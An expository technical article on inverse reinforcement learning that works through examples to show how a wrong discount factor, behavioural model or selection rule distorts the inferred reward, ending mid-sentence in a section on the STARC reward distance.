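# How wrong assumptions about the discount factor and other parameters affect inverse reinforcement learning

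## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and what must it assume?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent, or demonstrator, may be a person, an animal or another computer program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer assigns scores to outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the score. Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

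IRL is appealing in practice because many tasks are easy to demonstrate but hard to score. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. IRL also resembles the study of revealed preference in economics. However, most work on eliciting preferences looks at single choices, whereas IRL looks at sequences of them, as Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. When choices have consequences at different times, inferring preferences from them requires an assumption about how patient the chooser is.

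### A cup of coffee as a decision problem

IRL usually describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. Suppose a person who wants coffee can make either instant or filter. Instant coffee is ready at once. Filter coffee tastes better but takes a while, and one time in ten the pot boils over and there is no coffee.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | make instant | coffee (certain) | 6 |
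| kitchen | put the pot on | waiting (certain) | 0 |
| waiting | wait | coffee (probability 0.9) | 10 |
| waiting | wait | no coffee (probability 0.1) | 0 |

The *states* are the situations the person can be in, and the *actions* are the options in each. The *transition probabilities*, or dynamics, give the chance of each next state s' after action a in state s. The *reward function* R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each transition. All rewards after the coffee are assumed to be zero. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

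A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its long-run value is the total discounted reward it earns on average. Q∗(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. In the kitchen, Q∗ is 6 for instant coffee and 0 + γ × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0), or 9γ, for the pot. The pot is therefore worth more than instant coffee when γ = 0.9 (8.1) but less when γ = 0.5 (4.5), and the two are equal at γ = 2/3. An onlooker who sees the person choose instant coffee could infer either that the person is impatient or that they don't think much of filter coffee.

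### Three rules that link reward to behaviour

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the problem roughly as follows. A demonstrator has computed a policy from a reward function R, given some dynamics and some discount factor. The learner observes the policy but not R, and has to return a reward function as similar as possible to R. To do this it needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The learner inverts this rule to find a reward function that would have produced the observed policy. Most IRL algorithms use one of three such rules.

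The optimality model assumes that the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q∗ in each state. If a person who normally brews coffee makes instant even once, the model can explain it only if both options have exactly the same Q∗.

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q∗(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q∗(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b open in state s. A larger β means less noise. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the person in the kitchen puts the pot on 89 percent of the time. With β = 0.5 the figure falls to 74 percent.

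The maximal causal entropy (MCE) model puts the randomness into the goal itself. The demonstrator picks the policy π that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ],

where H is Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and α is the weight on it. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" value in place of Q∗:

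Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s', b)/α) ].

In the coffee example the two noisy models agree when α = 1/β, because the person has only one real choice to make. They differ when later states also offer choices. Suppose the person can wait for the pot either at the table or at the window, with no difference in reward. The Boltzmann-rational probability of putting the pot on stays at 89 percent, but under the MCE model with α = 1 it rises to 94 percent, because that model favours actions that leave more options open later. Skalse and Abate motivate this with a traveller who knows that they make mistakes, and so may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections to miss. This preference for options also means that an MCE demonstrator may take a suboptimal action more often than the best one, which a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator never does.

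Economists derive the MCE formula differently. In their models, the person always takes the best action, but which action is best depends partly on things the analyst can't see, such as a headache. Rawat and Rust show that if these unseen influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the choice probabilities match those of the MCE model. The formula can therefore be right even if people make no errors and have no taste for randomness. Rawat and Rust also doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake.

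All three models need a discount factor and the dynamics. The Boltzmann-rational model also needs β, and the MCE model needs α. In practice, the analyst or the designer of the algorithm supplies these, because the observed behaviour alone does not. Economists usually estimate the transition probabilities from data and then assume that the demonstrator believes them, an assumption they call rational expectations. A person who wrongly thinks that the pot boils over half the time would violate it. The designer has more freedom in choosing the noise parameters. For example, doubling every reward and halving β gives the same Boltzmann-rational policy, so a designer can fix β at 1 and change only the scale of the inferred reward. Rawat and Rust report that economists often treat the discount factor as known in advance, though some estimate it.

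A *misspecification* is any difference between the assumed model, or one of its parameters, and whatever produced the behaviour. Skalse and Abate think some misspecification is unavoidable when the demonstrators are human, except perhaps in very narrow domains. All three standard models assume that the demonstrator chooses optimally, with at most some noise, and data from real people differ observably from what such models generate.

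### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even if the model is correct, behaviour does not determine a single reward function. This problem is called *partial identifiability*. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward that depends only on the state and the action consists of |S| × |A| numbers. A policy has only |S| × (|A| − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The behaviour therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. In Rawat and Rust's terms, choice probabilities reveal the differences between the Q-values in a state but not their level.

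Much of this ambiguity is harmless, because different reward functions can rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that, for given dynamics and γ, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of positive scaling, S'-redistribution and potential shaping turns one into the other.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. It works like a change of currency.

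S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. In the example, waiting gives a reward of 10 if the coffee arrives and 0 if the pot boils over. The odds are nine to one that the coffee arrives, so the average is 9, the same as if the reward were 9 in both cases. As long as those odds hold, a person who minds spilt coffee a great deal will behave the same as one who does not mind it at all.

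Potential shaping is the change that matters most for the discount factor. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition from s to s'. Along any path through the states, the discounted total becomes

Σₜ γᵗ [ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ]

= Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + Σₜ [ γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) ] = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − Φ(s₀).

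In the second sum, adjacent terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The cancellation works only if the shaping term uses the same γ that discounts the rewards. If Φ is −20 in the waiting state and 0 everywhere else, shaping the coffee rewards with γ = 0.9 gives a reward of −18 for putting the pot on and adds 20 to the reward for the waiting step, raising its average to 29. At γ = 0.9, the later 20 is worth exactly 18 one step earlier, so the changes cancel and the pot is still worth −18 + 0.9 × 29 = 8.1. At γ = 0.8, the pot is worth 7.2 under the original reward, which still beats instant coffee at 6. Under the shaped reward it is worth −18 + 0.8 × 29 = 5.2, so instant coffee wins. Behaviour at γ = 0.9 therefore cannot distinguish the two reward functions, even though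 they favour different choices at γ = 0.8.

How much ambiguity remains depends on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy with known parameters determines the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Scaling is no longer an ambiguity because, with β or α fixed, larger rewards make the behaviour less noisy. Every reward that fits the data therefore orders policies correctly, provided that the model is right and the dynamics and discount factor don't change afterwards. The optimality model leaves more ambiguity. If the person could also choose tea but always put the pot on, an observer who assumed optimality would learn that the pot beats the other two options, but not whether tea beats instant coffee. Under the noisy models, the person would sometimes choose tea or instant coffee, and the observer could infer which they preferred from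 how often they chose each.

Since many rewards fit the same behaviour, every learner also needs a *selection rule* to choose one of them. The rule may be a penalty on large rewards, a prior over plausible ones, or a reference action whose reward the analyst fixes in advance. Economists favour the reference action, but Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. In their extreme case, the learner returns the logarithm of each action's observed probability as that action's reward. For the person in the kitchen (with β = 1), that means −0.12 for putting the pot on, −2.22 for making instant, and zero for everything that follows. This reward reproduces the 89 percent exactly, but it attributes the choice to a preference for the act of putting the pot on and places no value on the coffee itself.

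Whether such a result is a failure depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses. The first is imitation learning, where it does not fundamentally matter whether the inferred reward matches the demonstrator's real motives, as long as it helps to copy their behaviour, so the coffee-machine reward would be good enough. The second is learning what the demonstrator wants, in order to help them or predict what they will do in new circumstances, and this requires a reward that matches their motives. Rawat and Rust describe an example of the second use, in which economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and used the estimates to predict the effects of lower taxes. Denmark had hardly varied the tax, so there was little past behaviour under a lower tax to copy.

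### One symbol, three discount factors

Discussions of IRL often use a single γ for up to three different numbers. The demonstrator has a discount factor γ, the learner assumes a discount factor γ̂ when it inverts the behavioural model, and whoever later uses the inferred reward to rank policies or to plan applies a third, γₑ. In the loan example, γ and γ̂ were both 0.9 and γₑ was 0.8, so the learner's assumption was correct and the problem came entirely from the later use. A misspecified discount factor usually means instead that γ̂ differs from γ. Skalse and Abate distinguish all three in their theorems, and consider it quite natural to learn a reward from an agent with one discount factor and use it with another.

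Setting γ̂ equal to γ is hard in practice. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that designers typically select the discount factor "in a somewhat arbitrary way", and that it can be difficult to determine afterwards which value a given policy was based on. Economists have studied when choice data can reveal the discount factor, and the conditions are demanding. Designers may also choose a less realistic value to reduce computation. The simplest method for solving a decision problem is to apply its value equation repeatedly, which multiplies the worst-case error by γ each round. Cutting that error a hundredfold takes about 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99.

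When the demonstrators are human, no designer can supply the discount factor γ, and experiments do not provide a value that is safe to borrow. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Individual discount rates*, pooled estimates from laboratory and field experiments in economics. The discussion-paper version reports that the estimates vary widely, with a mean annual discount rate of 0.33 after correction for publication bias. It also finds that people tend to be less patient about health than about money, and more patient when the experimenter frames the choice negatively. The same person may therefore need different values of γ for different decisions. Exponential discounting with a single γ may also be the wrong form. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate that people multiply the value of anything that is not immediate by an extra factor,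 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards, on top of ordinary exponential discounting.

The economists' discount *rate* is also a different quantity from the discount *factor*, although some machine-learning papers use the two names interchangeably. A rate of 0.33 a year corresponds to a factor of 1/1.33, or about 0.75 a year. To match that rate, γ should be about 0.976 if each step in the model lasts a month, and about 0.9992 if it lasts a day. A designer who models daily decisions and sets γ to 0.99 assumes that a reward a year away is worth less than 3 percent of its immediate value, whereas the experimental average implies about 75 percent.

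## How does a wrong discount factor change the inferred reward?

If the assumed discount factor is too low, the inferred reward for present actions includes value that comes from the future. Assuming too high a factor has the opposite effect. Both results follow from a short algebraic derivation, which is shortest for the MCE model.

### Working backwards from a policy

Let V(s) be the soft value of state s, α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b)/α). It measures how well the demonstrator can expect to do from s onwards, including the bonus for randomness. The MCE policy is then

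π(a | s) = exp( [Q_soft(s, a) − V(s)] / α ).

Write R(s, a) for the average reward of taking action a in state s. Q_soft(s, a) is this reward plus γE[V(s')], so taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

The learner can observe π but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the policy alone puts no restriction on V. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state, and exactly one reward function produces the observed policy with v as its value function. A learner that assumes γ̂ will therefore accept every reward of the form

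R̂(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ̂ E[v(s')].

A learner can reproduce the behaviour perfectly with any assumed discount factor γ̂ that is at least 0 and less than 1, even a badly wrong one, so a good fit is no evidence that γ̂ is right.

One of the functions the learner may use for v is the true V. With that choice, comparing the two equations gives the error:

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + (γ − γ̂) E[V(s')].

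In the coffee example, let γ = 0.9 and α = 1. Waiting for the pot is worth 9 on average, and nothing of value follows. A learner that assumes γ̂ = 0.5 adds 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 to the reward for putting the pot on, which is really zero. It then values putting the pot on at 3.6 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.1, as the person does, so it predicts the same 89 percent. But it wrongly attributes part of the choice to the person liking the act of putting the pot on.

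With γ̂ = 0.99, the inferred reward for putting the pot on becomes negative, at −0.81. A person that patient should choose filter coffee even more often than this one does, so the learner infers that this person dislikes making it.

The learner may choose some other v, of course. Writing Φ for V − v, the full set of rewards it can return is

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + (γ − γ̂) E[V(s')] + γ̂ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

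The last two terms are potential shaping, with γ̂ in place of γ. In the coffee example, no choice of Φ can cancel the error and leave the true reward, because at γ̂ = 0.5 instant coffee is worth more than the pot under the true reward, by 6 to 4.5.

A definition by Cao and colleagues shows how general this is. They call two decision problems *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γ E[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̂ E[w̃(s')]

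can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. (They also allow the dynamics to differ between the two problems.) If the true reward explained the same policy under both γ and γ̂, its two value functions would satisfy this equation. One of them would have to be constant, and the equation would then force the other to be constant too. So in such an environment the true reward remains among the candidates only if every state is worth the same to the demonstrator, who then has no reason to look ahead at all. The condition holds when actions differ enough in where they lead, because the equation has to hold once for every state and action, while w and w̃ together contain only two unknown numbers per state.

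Cao and colleagues use the same condition to show that an analyst can recover the reward up to a constant by observing two demonstrators who share it but have different, known discount factors. However, the calculation can be unstable if the two policies carry nearly the same information.

### The Boltzmann-rational model and the case γ̂ = 0

The Boltzmann-rational model leads to nearly the same equation. Let V∗(s) be the highest Q∗ in state s. The demonstrator takes the action with the highest Q∗ most often, so the probabilities show how far every other action falls short of it:

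R(s, a) = (1/β) log [ π(a | s) / max_b π(b | s) ] + V∗(s) − γ E[V∗(s')].

As in the MCE model, a learner that assumes a discount factor γ̂ instead of the true γ can keep every Q-value the same and change only how much of it comes from immediate reward and how much from discounted future value. This gives R̂ = R + (γ − γ̂)E[V∗(s')], which is the MCE formula with V∗ in place of the soft value.

The two models give different errors in the inferred reward when later states offer choices. If the person can wait at the table or at the window, the waiting state has a soft value of 9 + log 2, or 9.69, and the error in the reward for putting the pot on rises from 3.6 to 3.88. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the error stays at 3.6.

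In the extreme case, γ̂ is zero. With v = V, the inferred reward is then R + γE[V(s')], which is the Q-value. The learner treats the value of everything an action leads to as an immediate reward for taking it, so putting the pot on appears to be worth 8.1 in itself. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that when the discount factor is zero, the model reduces to the multinomial logit, a standard tool for one-off choices such as which product to buy.

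Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, which comes close to setting γ̂ to zero, though few designers would do that on purpose. They examine a popular family of maximum-entropy methods that give each path through the states a probability proportional to its chance under the dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. They find that, compared with the policy of an MCE demonstrator, this amounts to making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward.

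One reward, α log π(a | s), fits whatever γ̂ the learner assumes. The learner returns it when v is zero everywhere, because γ̂ then multiplies zero. Rawat and Rust warn about this degenerate reward, which is unaffected by a wrong γ̂ only because it contains no information about the future.

### When the extra term is large

Cao and colleagues note that adding a constant to every reward leaves an MCE policy unchanged. The extra term (γ − γ̂)E[V(s')] would be such a constant if V were the same in every state. The term therefore distorts the comparison of actions only through differences in V between states, and the size of those differences depends on how long the consequences of a choice last.

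Suppose that a person chooses between two doors. The first leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the second leads to a room that gives no reward, and neither room has an exit. The value of the first room is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, and the value of the second is 0. With v = V, a learner that assumes γ̂ = 0.98 infers a reward of 2 per step in the first room instead of 1, and a reward of 1 for walking through the first door instead of 0. Both are too high by 0.01 × 100 = 1, the error in the discount factor times the value of the room. At γ̂ = 0.95, the inferred rewards are 5 and 4. In general, the learner multiplies the reward in the first room by (1 − γ̂)/(1 − γ), so the error depends on how far each discount factor is from 1. For example, a learner that assumes 0.99 when the true discount factor is 0.999 infers ten times the true reward in that room.

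The same 0.01 matters far less if the person can undo a bad choice. If the empty room has a door to the room with the reward, someone who picks the empty room by mistake loses only about one step's reward. Leaving noise aside, the room with the reward is worth 100 and the empty room 99. The part of the error that could affect the choice between them falls from 1 to 0.01.

### A small early reward against a large late one

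In the door example, part of the error was in the reward inferred for the act of choosing a door. Often the learner has reason to rule out rewards for the choice itself, for instance because nothing notable happens between a choice and its payoff. The error must then be in the reward inferred for the payoff.

Take a choice between an early reward r now and a late reward L after n steps in which nothing happens. Under either noisy model, the relative frequency of the two choices depends on γⁿL − r. If the learner knows r and the noise level, it can work out what the late reward is worth to the person now. It then converts this present value back into a future one using its own discount factor:

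γ̂ⁿ L̂ = γⁿ L, so L̂ = L (γ/γ̂)ⁿ.

In the coffee example, n is 1. If the learner assumes that γ̂ = 0.5 and that putting the pot on has no reward of its own, it infers an average reward of 16.2 for the waiting step instead of 9. The ratio compounds over longer delays. The table shows what the learner infers when γ = 0.99 and the true late reward is 100.

| Assumed γ̂ | 10 steps' delay | 50 steps' delay | 100 steps' delay |
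|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 151 | 786 | 6,182 |
| 0.98 | 111 | 166 | 276 |
| 0.99 (correct) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 95 | 78 | 60 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 64 | 40 |

With a true γ of 0.99 and a reward 50 steps away, the learner overestimates the reward by a factor of 1.66 at γ̂ = 0.98 and 7.9 at γ̂ = 0.95. When γ̂ is too high, the learner underestimates the late reward, but since γ̂ cannot exceed 1, the inferred reward cannot fall below γⁿ times the true reward, or 60.5% of it for n = 50 steps. When γ̂ is too low, the overestimate has no upper limit.

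Suppose people's daily discount factor is really about 0.9992, the experimental average, but a designer assumes 0.99. The learner will then overstate a reward a year away by a factor of about 29.

The factor by which the learner misestimates a late reward depends on the delay, so it can wrongly infer which late rewards the person prefers. At γ̂ = 0.98, the learner inflates a reward 10 steps away by 11 percent and one 100 steps away by 176 percent. Someone who values the two equally on arrival will appear to value the more distant one about two and a half times as much. Whether this does any harm depends on how the analyst uses the inferred reward, because the distortion cancels if the reward is always used with the learner's own γ̂.

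### How the selection rule decides where the error falls

In the door and delay examples, the same kind of mistake affected different parts of the reward. In one, the learner kept V as its value function, and in the other, it assumed that nothing happened along the way. Both assumptions are rules for selecting one reward from those that fit the behaviour, and the behaviour can't show which rule is better. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) finds no general consensus on how to make this selection. Analysts often rely on heuristics or choose based on what they need the reward for.

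The economists' reference-action rule fixes the reward of one action, a₀, at zero in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues give the example of an outside option, such as not buying anything, to which an analyst may reasonably assign no immediate reward. They also extend the idea to fixing the average reward over several actions. With a single reference action, setting R̂(s, a₀) = 0 in the general formula gives

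v(s) = −α log π(a₀ | s) + γ̂ E[v(s') | s, a₀].

This is an ordinary value equation. It has one unknown and one equation per state, and because γ̂ is below 1 it has exactly one solution. In matrix form, with P₀ for the transition probabilities under the reference action and π₀ for the list of its probabilities in each state, the solution is

v = −α (I − γ̂ P₀)⁻¹ log π₀.

Put in words, v(s) is the discounted total of −α log π(a₀ | s) along a path on which the demonstrator always takes the reference action. It is high where the demonstrator rarely takes that action, because such states must offer something better. The inferred reward of any other action is then

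R̂(s, a) = α log [ π(a | s) / π(a₀ | s) ] + γ̂ ( E[v(s') | s, a₀] − E[v(s') | s, a] ).

The first term compares how often the demonstrator takes the two actions, and the second corrects for the states they lead to. The discount factor affects this correction both as a multiplier and through v.

In a small example, an untrained person chooses each year between doing nothing and taking a course that leaves them trained for good. A trained person chooses each year between doing nothing and working. Doing nothing has a reward of zero and leaves the person's state unchanged, so it is a natural reference action. Suppose α is 1, the untrained person takes the course half the time, and the trained person works 90 percent of the time. Then v is log 2/(1 − γ̂) for the untrained state and log 10/(1 − γ̂) for the trained state.

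The inferred reward for a year's work is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, whatever γ̂ is. Working and doing nothing both leave the person trained, so the correction vanishes. For the course, the first term is zero and the correction is

R̂(course) = −1.61 × γ̂/(1 − γ̂).

If the person's true discount factor is 0.9, their disutility from the course is 14.5, between six and seven times what they gain from a year's work. A learner that assumes 0.8 infers a disutility of 6.4, one that assumes 0.95 infers 30.6, and one that assumes zero infers that the person doesn't mind the course at all. An analyst's estimate of how much people dislike studying would therefore depend almost entirely on the assumed γ̂, even though the learner has unlimited data and the right reference reward, dynamics and noise level.

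A different rule is to allow only rewards that depend on the state. Shehab and colleagues say that adversarial IRL, a method that aims for rewards that carry over to new environments, often selects such rewards. Suppose that the demonstrator's reward really does have this form. Two actions in the same state then differ only in where they lead, so the behaviour reveals differences in γE[V(s')]. The learner reads them as differences in γ̂E[v(s')]. If the actions are varied enough to settle v up to a constant, v must be (γ/γ̂)V plus that constant, and the general formula becomes

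R̂(s) = R(s) + (γ/γ̂ − 1) V(s) + constant.

The error now falls on the reward inferred for the demonstrator's current state. If the assumed discount factor γ̂ is too low, states that lead to high reward appear rewarding in themselves. For example, a hallway outside a room that contains a reward would seem to have a high reward of its own.

Assumptions about how the reward varies over time can narrow the set of rewards that fit the demonstrator's behavior. Cao and colleagues show that when a task ends after a fixed number of steps and the analyst knows the final reward, a reward function that stays the same throughout can be unique up to a constant, provided that the available actions lead through sufficiently varied mixtures of states. The demonstrator's policy changes as the deadline approaches, and those changes help identify the reward. But V also changes, and the error term (γ − γ̂)E[V(s')]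 changes with it, so a learner with the wrong γ̂ may find that no reward that stays the same over time fits. Shehab and colleagues let the reward vary over time and choose the one that switches least often. An analyst who used this rule with a wrong discount factor could infer a change in what the demonstrator wants when only the time remaining has changed.

### The optimality model

The oldest version of the problem has no noise in it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the first paper to introduce IRL formally, describes all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation step by step. Let the reward depend only on the state, and write it as a list r with one number per state. Relabel the actions so that the demonstrator always takes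 the one called a∗. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities for action a. The value of following the observed policy satisfies

V = r + γ P_a∗ V, so V = (I − γ P_a∗)⁻¹ r.

The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average, which means that P_a∗V must be at least as large as P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's inequalities:

(P_a∗ − P_a) (I − γ P_a∗)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

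*Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that these inequalities are strict if and only if the observed policy is the only optimal one. A reward that is the same in every state always satisfies the non-strict inequalities, because it makes every policy optimal.

The discount factor appears only in the step that turns r into V. The inequalities themselves compare values, and the set of functions V that satisfy them is the same for every γ. What changes with γ̂ is the conversion of those values back into rewards, r̂ = V − γ̂P_a∗V. Keeping V and replacing γ with γ̂ therefore gives

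r̂ = r + (γ − γ̂) P_a∗V,

which is the earlier error formula for the action that the demonstrator takes. It also means that noiseless behaviour gives no more warning of a wrong discount factor than noisy behaviour does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result for whole sets of optimal policies. Any set that is optimal for some reward at one discount factor is also optimal for some reward at any other, including a factor close to zero.

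The inferred reward may also depend on the action. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the fitting rewards for an assumed γ̂ are then exactly those of the form

R̂(s, a) = v(s) − γ̂ E[v(s')] − ζ(s, a),

where v is any function of the state, and the penalty ζ is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the rest. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) builds rewards from the same parts. This is the MCE formula with −ζ in place of α log π(a | s).

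A wrong γ̂ has a less clear-cut effect here because the penalties are free. Suppose that a person always puts the pot on and that the learner takes the reward for doing so to be zero. Let I be the reward for instant coffee and F the average reward for the waiting step. The learner accepts any pair for which γ̂F is at least I. At γ̂ = 0.9, F must be at least 1.11 times I, and at γ̂ = 0.5 it must be at least twice I. The true values, I = 6 and F = 9, meet the condition for any γ̂ of at least 2/3, so a learner that assumed 0.8 would keep them as a candidate, while one that assumed 0.5 would exclude them. Assuming too high a value admits false candidates instead. At γ̂ = 0.99 the learner accepts I = 8.5 and F = 9, although a person with γ = 0.9 and those rewards would have made instant coffee. If the person always makes instant coffee, a low γ̂ admits false candidates and a high one may exclude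 the true rewards.

The learner still has to return a single reward. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, the learner maximises the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the best alternative, summed over all states, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The λ term favours solutions with many zeros, and every reward must stay within a fixed range. Dong's survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives a related version that requires the demonstrator's action to beat the alternatives by a margin of 1 and penalises large reward weights.

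Such rules do not recover the true reward exactly, even when the learner has a complete optimal policy. Zhu and colleagues tested theirs on a 16 × 16 grid in which each move had a 10 percent chance of going in a random direction. The inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 would mean that the two were proportional. The optimal policy for the inferred reward chose the same action as the original policy in 94 percent of states. An error in γ̂ would add to these discrepancies.

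The effect can be abrupt, because a penalty on absolute rewards tends to make each reward either as large as possible or zero. To apply the rule of Zhu and colleagues to the coffee drinker, attach the rewards to states: W for waiting, F for having filter coffee, N for ending up with no coffee, and I for having instant. Hold everything before and after at zero. In the kitchen, the gap between the pot and instant coffee is

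W + γ̂ (0.9 F + 0.1 N) − I.

Each reward adds to the learner's score only if the size of its coefficient in this expression exceeds λ. With λ = 0.6, a learner that assumes γ̂ = 0.9 gives filter coffee the highest reward in the permitted range, because the coefficient is 0.81. At γ̂ = 0.5 the coefficient is only 0.45, so the learner gives filter coffee zero reward and explains the same behaviour by a positive reward for waiting and a negative reward for instant coffee.

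## Can an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor ruin the inference?

For the noisy models, every error calculated so far shrinks to zero as γ̂ approaches γ, as long as the selection rule stays the same. This suggests that a learner with a nearly correct discount factor may always infer a nearly correct reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate ask more generally whether a mostly accurate behavioural model ensures a mostly accurate reward. If it does, misspecification may be manageable, but if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, the problem may be practically insurmountable.

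They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a useful guarantee about the inference. This worst-case result establishes that a ruinous case always exists, but not how often one occurs.

### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define robustness by comparing the learner's behavioural model, f, with the rule that the demonstrator really follows, g. If the true reward is R₂, the learner observes the policy g(R₂) and returns some R₁ that explains it, so that f(R₁) = g(R₂). Let d(R₁, R₂) be a distance between reward functions. The model f is *ε-robust to misspecification with g* if it meets four conditions:

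1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce too.
4. f and g are not the same function.

Condition 1, the core of the definition, requires every reward that the learner might return to lie within ε of the truth. Condition 2 requires the same when the demonstrator follows f. Without condition 2, a model could satisfy the definition even if f maps two very different rewards to the same policy, as long as g never produces that policy. Condition 3 ensures that the learner never observes behaviour that its model rules out, and condition 4 requires only that the model is wrong.

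The first two conditions apply to every pair of reward functions, so one counterexample violates them. When the only mistake is in the discount factor, f and g are the same kind of model with different values of γ, so we write them as f_γ̂ for the learner and f_γ for the demonstrator.

Skalse and Abate also give an equivalent condition that is easier to picture, for cases where d is zero for any two rewards that produce the same behaviour under f. The learner's model is then ε-robust exactly when the demonstrator always behaves as the model would predict for some reward within ε of the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its main analysis that the expert follows the learner's model exactly, but an extension uses a similar condition. It requires only that one nearby reward explain the expert's behaviour in every environment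 under study, and the learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert itself performs. A demonstrator with a different discount factor will generally violate this weaker assumption, because the reward that explains their behaviour is R + (γ − γ̂)E[V(s')], and V changes between environments.

### How far apart are two rewards?

The definition needs a sensible distance d between reward functions, and the obvious candidates don't work. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change which policies are preferred. Conversely, a reward function close to zero is numerically close to its negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Held-out data can test the inferred reward only in the situations it contains, and a policy that optimises the reward will tend to leave those situations. Training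 a policy on the inferred reward and scoring it by the true one takes a lot of computation, and a bad score may come from the training rather than the inferred reward.

Their solution, *standardised reward comparison* (STARC), first removes every difference between rewards that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate explain their theorem with a three-state environment, in which an agent in state s₀ can go directly to s₂, where the task ends, or take a detour through s₁. If the direct route gives a reward of 8, and the detour gives 0 on the first leg and 10 on the second, we can write the reward as (0, 10, 8), for the first leg, the second leg and the direct route. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 1 more than the direct route.

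The first step is to find the *canonical form*, which is the reward with the smallest sum of squares among those that potential shaping and S'-redistribution can produce from the original. All of these rewards rank policies identically. For (0, 10, 8), the canonical form is (0.356, 0.320, −0.356), which still makes the detour worth 1 more than the direct route.

The second step is *normalisation*, which divides the canonical form by its length (the square root of its sum of squares). This removes differences of scale and gives (0.597, 0.537, −0.597). If a reward makes all policies equally good, its canonical form is zero, and normalisation leaves it at zero.

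The third step takes half the ordinary straight-line distance between the two normalised rewards. Writing c(R) for the canonical form and ‖·‖ for length,

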